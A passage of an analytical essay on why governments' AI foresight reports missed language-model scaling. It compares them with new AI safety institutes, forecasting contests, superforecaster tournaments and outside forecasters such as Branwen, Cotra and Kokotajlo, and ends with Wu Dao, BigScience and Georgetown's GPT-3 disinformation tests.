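How the commission was set up may matter as much as what its members knew. According to the NSCAI, members of Congress nominated twelve commissioners and cabinet secretaries nominated the other three. Politicians tend to choose prominent people, and the commissioners had demanding jobs elsewhere, so staff presumably did most of the drafting. When fifteen people must approve a report, they also tend to favour topics on which none of them disagrees strongly.

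The case shows that a group could have enough AI experts and still miss scaling. A better explanation is that neither American report came from a group with someone whose job was to track the largest models and report how fast they were improving. Whittlestone and Clark's paper offers some support for this explanation, since Clark had worked at OpenAI and the paper treated the scaling laws as a planning tool in the same year. But this is one paper, and Clark's company stood to gain if people took large models seriously.

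### The institutes set up since 2023

Britain changed course quickly once ministers were interested. Its taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the taskforce started with £100 million and wide exemptions from civil service rules on hiring and pay, and that it assembled a strong research team within three months. It received another £240 million in 2025. This supports the commission's view that governments could compete for technical staff if they offered serious work and cut the delays.

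The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. These staff are much closer to the kind of specialist the earlier reports lacked. A government source gave Negele and colleagues an unofficial estimate that at least 300 people across the institute and its parent department work on AI policy or on understanding where AI is going.

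The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Like its British counterpart, it can work on national security. Government recruitment has also risen, though from almost nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nine new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, about 2% of the total, went into government in 2024, while 288 went into industry.

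### The closure of the team behind Global Trends

In August 2025, while the United States was building up its capacity to test AI models, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group. The group was the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote *Global Trends*, and it was the country's best-known source of long-range foresight.

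In a fact sheet giving its reasons, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda, and said that a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* broke professional standards of analysis. It gave no examples from the draft. It also complained that the draft's agenda ran counter to the president's national security priorities, which is an objection to the conclusions, not the quality of the work. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave The New York Times another explanation, that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

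Neither account mentions AI, so the group was not closed because of how it had handled language models. But the closure removed the team that could have learned from the omission in the 2021 edition. Gabbard also told Jason Matheny's former agency, which funds research for the intelligence community, to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts.

The National Intelligence Council itself still exists, and it prepared the annual threat assessment that ODNI (2026) published in March. That assessment helps Congress and the public understand threats to the United States, but it does not replace a study of the next twenty years.

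### What continental Europe knows

In a 2025 speech that Negele and colleagues quote, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, which it settled in 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026. This is a politician's recollection from years later, but the 2050 date is close to the median answers in surveys of researchers from that period.

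In a RAND Europe study published in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026, Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe still has limited awareness of progress at the frontier of AI. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers to demand information from companies, but it started with €46 million, less than half the British institute's initial funding, for a much larger territory. It also hires more slowly than the British institute, pays less flexibly and has no defence mandate. France has grouped existing bodies under a new name. Germany has AI units in many ministries but no national institute, and many of its best-qualified scientists work in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes.

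The study reviews about 300 publications and judges awareness mostly from budgets, staff and legal mandates. It did not test what officials in Berlin or Brussels know. A small, well-connected team might know more than a large one, as the American commission's long list of experts suggests. Still, Negele and colleagues' point that Europe lacks political will more than talent is useful in considering a remedy.

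### Testing models and looking ahead

The new institutes have clearly improved governments' ability to evaluate what existing models can do. A government that wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a computer network can now ask its own staff to find out. Foresight is a different task, because it considers what will follow if models keep changing.

There are some signs of progress on the second. The AI Security Institute lists informing policymakers about the state of frontier AI as one of its three main routes to impact. One of its teams tracks indicators and warning signs and writes briefs for government decision makers, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. Repeated model evaluations also produce trend data that can be used in forecasts, whether or not forecasting is the aim.

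It is hard to tell how well governments use this material. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with some government agencies and companies. The better British foresight papers after ChatGPT came from the Government Office for Science, and the first appeared in October 2023, when the taskforce was only a few months old. Taskforce staff may have helped with that paper, but it is weak evidence that a specialist institute improves foresight. The United States now does more evaluation and less long-range work than before.

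According to The Star, the British institute also does not learn how companies train today's top models. In 2020, anyone could read some of this information for the models of the time. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" and "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported the models' size, training data and compute, so an official could relate each model's results to what went into it. The institute's researchers can see how scores rise from one release to the next, but they can only estimate how much of the rise came from scale.

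The institute could settle some of this doubt by publishing predictions of its own test results a year in advance and letting outsiders score them. A good record would show that its staff can predict models' capabilities as well as measure them.

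## Whether forecasters and other public bodies did better

Since at least 2021, people outside government have published predictions of AI test results and had them scored. They are a useful comparison group for the foresight teams because they did not have to please a ministry or get their work cleared. Explanations specific to government are weaker if these forecasters also underestimated language models. If a few of them did much better, it matters what they did differently.

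### Paid forecasts for June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Entries closed at the end of September 2021, sixteen months after GPT-3 and six months after *Global Trends 2040*.

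Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. The best system scored 6.9% on MATH when the forecasting contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were at the far upper edge of the probability ranges the forecasters had given.

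The MATH result was partly bad luck for the forecasters, because Google published it on the day the forecasts came due. A deadline one day earlier would have made them look much better. Google's system, Minerva, was a language model about three times the size of GPT-3, with further training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning, attempted each problem many times and chose the most common answer, so scale was only part of the reason for the jump. The MMLU result did not depend on timing, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached almost the same score in March. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Chinchilla's score beat even the contest's forecast of 63.4% for mid-2023.

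Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have made some of them look more confident than they were. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, published a separate prediction for MATH that was even further off. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, whose members could enter any range. The score reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

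The forecasters made their largest errors on the two language-model benchmarks. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, and somewhat underestimated it on a video test, so they were not pessimistic about AI in general.

They also had no financial reason to guess low. Hypermind paid them according to a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. In the simplest such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability r and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

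p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

and this is smallest when r equals p. A government drafter who expects more blame for a false alarm than for an omission has a reason to shade a claim downwards. These forecasters had none and still came out far too low, so sincere disbelief was enough to produce the error. Caution may have added to it inside government, but there was less need for it as an explanation.

The forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, though, which was a milder mistake than leaving out the trend, as the foresight reports did. They expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt at the time because most people would score below 50%. AI reached that score three years early. A 2021 government report that made the same forecast would have been ahead of every official document discussed so far.

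The forecasters also had help that a foresight team does not get. Steinhardt's group had created MATH, and by asking about it they pointed the forecasters to language models. At least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. A foresight team has to choose its own questions, and the contest did not test how many of these forecasters would have thought to ask this one.

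Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the paid forecasters. No researchers had registered predictions, so the evidence was mostly Steinhardt's surprise at the forecast for 2025 and colleagues' reactions. The suspicion fits the surveys, in which researchers gave distant dates for human-level AI. Practice seems to have helped. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt registered personal forecasts in July 2022 for the following summer, and this time both results fell comfortably inside the expected range. *Global Trends* came out only once every four years and did not make predictions of this kind, which left little chance to learn in the same way.

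### Superforecasters against AI experts

A larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, allows a comparison between generalists and specialists. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have outstanding records on questions about world events, and the others were mostly experts in particular risks, including AI. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

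| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. Four questions are a small sample, and their outcomes are related because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four.

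Across all subjects in the tournament, the domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 600,000 from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI, and there their forecasts were more accurate. A foresight team in 2022 could not have told from the experts' enthusiasm alone in which field their forecasts would be more accurate.

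Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the trend. Even the group's median forecast, which was much more accurate than its typical member, did not clearly beat the algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that this was partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that a team with no special insight into AI could have done reasonably well by finding the right measurements and extending their trends a little further.

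Most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after ChatGPT made language models famous. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what those leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Most people predicted a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054.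 According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

One of Todd's explanations is that people misread rising benchmark scores. Early progress tends to be multiplicative, so a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see little progress until late. Scores on MATH fit this pattern, as do those on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark that a reader mentioned to Steinhardt, where scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

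Todd's review is not a neutral sample, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined one survey about 2025 and found that the median benchmark forecasts were mostly close. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. But the groups in his review came in the same order as in the tournament, with AI experts ahead of superforecasters. The review covers no forecasts made before 2022, so it does not show how these groups would have judged GPT-3. Its findings still make it hard to attribute underestimation mainly to the habits of civil servants, since people with quite different jobs and incentives kept underestimating progress for years afterwards.

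### Branwen, Cotra and Kokotajlo

Before 2022, three writers outside government put the growth of AI models at the centre of their view of the future. None of them ran an AI laboratory.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, responded to GPT-3 within months. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued that GPT-3 was expensive by the standards of machine learning but cheap by those of governments and big science, so much larger models were likely. The essay took the curve that Brown and colleagues had fitted and extended it:

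L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss and C is compute in petaflop-days. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days give a loss of about 1.73, and a thousand times as much compute would lower it to about 1.24.

Branwen argued that a small fall in loss, such as 28% for a thousandfold increase, could reflect a large gain in understanding. A model that learns to predict text first picks up spelling, common words and grammar, which account for most of the fall in loss. The remaining errors are rare, and avoiding them increasingly depends on understanding what the text is about. For example, a model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" for a woman in a story would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. By comparison, people predicting English achieve roughly 0.7 bits per character. Branwen admitted that the argument had long felt like a magic trick, because the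 necessary model might have needed more text than exists, and that GPT-3 made it convincing.

Branwen had been surprised too, having expected the curve to bend before models reached 100 billion parameters. Branwen wrote "I don't know" about what abilities a further drop in loss would bring, and thought an arms race was unlikely because so few organisations believed in scaling. The arms race prediction was wrong, although Branwen could still point out in October 2020 that nobody else had trained a comparable model even a tenth of GPT-3's size. Branwen has revised the essay since 2020, sometimes with dated notes, so it is a less reliable record of views at the time than a printed report would be.

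Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. It also estimates how quickly spending would rise, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The forecast date is when someone could afford the required compute. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the 2020 forecast as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050.

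Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how well developers use it, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. If the required increase is R and the annual growth factor is g, the wait in years is

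T = ln(R) / ln(g)

For an increase of twelve orders of magnitude, about the distance the review refers to, T is about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, so one badly estimated number can shift the answer by a decade. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She had based it mainly on a paper on image classifiers, then assumed slower progress because nobody could optimise directly for a system that did not exist yet.

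Some readers give Ajeya Cotra less credit for her Bio Anchors model. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised the model, improved on it mostly by discarding the biological comparisons it is named for. That is a fair criticism of the headline date, but it doesn't address the projection of who would spend how much on computing, which is the part most relevant to a foresight team.

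*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an imaginary history that starts in 2022 and was written one year at a time, with each year taking the previous ones as given. In the story, companies turn GPT-3's successors into chatbots that people enjoy but intellectuals dismiss. By 2023 the excitement is enormous and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. By 2024 the biggest training run has used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the United States and China are fighting over chips. In 2025 "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", because developers prefer to let them work for longer before answering. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

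The order of events in Kokotajlo's story was remarkably close to what happened. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed him about what he got wrong. New chip factories came more slowly than he had predicted, and the chip shortage got worse. AI assistants learned from coding, mathematics and web research, rather than from games as he had imagined. His largest error was about propaganda. He had expected AI to flood politics with persuasive content and split the internet into rival territories, each with its own software. By 2026 he thought he had probably been wrong, though he was unsure how much covert influence goes unnoticed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that American chip restrictions and a strong AI player of the negotiation game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, about two and three years earlier than he had predicted, respectively.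 Disinformation was the one use of language models that many officials had taken up, so the best-known outsider shared their main worry and overestimated the problem.

All three extended a measured trend in loss or in the compute behind it, and asked who would pay for the next step. They were uncertain what future models would be able to do, but still thought the growth itself could be estimated. The American commission, by contrast, cited the GPT-3 paper but left out its scaling curve. Branwen and Cotra also worked directly from preprints, and Cotra credited discussions with Dario Amodei, whom Branwen named as one of the believers in scaling at OpenAI. *Global Trends 2040* lists nobody comparable among its contributors.

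Kokotajlo's method would have been the easiest for a government to copy, because foresight units routinely write scenarios. The National Intelligence Council wrote five for 2040, but none began with the price of a training run. The council could have written one that did without accepting Cotra's forecast. Even her estimate, which now looks late, gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036, within the council's horizon.

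### Picking winners afterwards

These three are easy to admire because events went their way. Many people write about the future, and some will be right by luck. Suppose that 200 people each publish a detailed forecast with a 2% chance of turning out impressively accurate. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

and four of them should do so on average. Readers in later years will remember those four. Branwen's essay has the same weakness in its praise of the handful of neural network enthusiasts who had foreseen the 2010s, since it does not count the people who were equally devoted to ideas that led nowhere.

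The three forecasts are also not independent. Kokotajlo took figures for falling compute costs and better algorithms from Cotra, and he told Collier that Cotra's work had prompted him to extrapolate the growth in model size. The agreement among the three forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be.

The same circle has produced confident forecasts that failed. Kokotajlo said in the interview that Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had expected AGI by now, as had a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At those rates, developments that the scenario puts a year away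 take 16 to 18 months. The error is modest compared with most people's, but a government that had planned around the scenario's dates would have been early.

Branwen's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), written six months before ChatGPT, predicted that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Branwen later called this the most important wrong prediction in the piece. It also predicted that larger models would become hard to fool with doctored images, which Branwen marked as unproven in 2025. So a writer who had understood scaling better than almost anyone still did not foresee how quickly the models would reach the public, which was what surprised governments most.

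It is fairer to judge such people's methods separately from their results. Cotra stated each assumption as a number, so critics could identify the one that failed and recalculate. The analyst John Crox put measured values into Tom Davidson's later version of her model and got a date of about 2030. Kokotajlo's story is harder to grade, because readers can be generous about what counts as a match, and he told Collier he had been lucky with the exact years. The tournament provides the best support for extending trends, because nobody chose the algorithm for having been right about AI.

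### Wu Dao, BigScience and Georgetown's tests

Some organisations with public money took large language models seriously in 2021 without publishing any long-range forecast.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government, announced its Wu Dao 2.0 model in June 2021. It worked with both text and images and had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. That comparison overstates Wu Dao's scale because it used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network handles any one piece of text, so its compute did not grow in proportion to its size. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes samples from Wu Dao and similar Chinese models as generally underwhelming. But the academy had organised more than a hundred researchers to build very large models within about a year of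 GPT-3. One of the project's leaders, Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, also helped to found Zhipu, the company that makes today's GLM models.

In France, the BigScience project grew out of talks in early 2021 between the AI company Hugging Face and the people who run the public supercomputer Jean Zay. French public agencies gave it computing time worth an estimated €3 million. More than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries took part, mostly as volunteers. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, they released BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. Its training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BLOOM was usually weaker than the best commercial models of its size, but the project gave public researchers direct experience of training a large language model.

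Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a university policy centre that advises government but is not a public body. Jason Matheny founded it mainly with money from Open Philanthropy. Ben Buchanan and three colleagues spent about six months testing GPT-3 on six tasks that a disinformation campaign might need, such as writing many short messages on one theme or rewriting a news story from a chosen angle. They published the results in May 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. In one experiment, people who read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and researchers selected were twice as likely to oppose sanctions on China as people who did not. No foresight unit is known to have studied GPT-3 by using it before then.

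Each of these groups had a practical reason to work directly with the models. The Beijing academy had a mandate to build AI, the French agencies had a supercomputer to allocate, and Buchanan's team had a question it could answer only by using a working model. They also had technical staff to act on what they learned. A foresight unit usually has to produce a report, which its staff can write from other documents without using a model.

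None of these projects required much foresight. A Chinese institute could decide to match GPT-3 out of national rivalry, without a view on what would follow. BigScience's organisers wanted researchers outside a few companies to be able to study large models, which was a good reason to build one even if scaling had been about to stop. These are also the projects that people remember, and many public laboratories with large computers did nothing similar.

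Testing GPT-3 did not ensure that CSET's researchers would forecast its successors well. In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, two of the four who had tested the model, published *AI and Compute*, which examined how much longer growth in computing power could drive AI progress. They calculated that if training compute kept growing at the rate OpenAI had reported in 2018, the largest training run would cost more than annual US GDP before the end of the decade. They expected a slowdown and advised policymakers to put more weight on algorithms and talent. The Stanford panel of 2021 had drawn a similar conclusion from the same growth rate. But slower growth in compute was enough to sustain progress, and Cotra's projection of spending, which had been public for more than a year, was the better guide.
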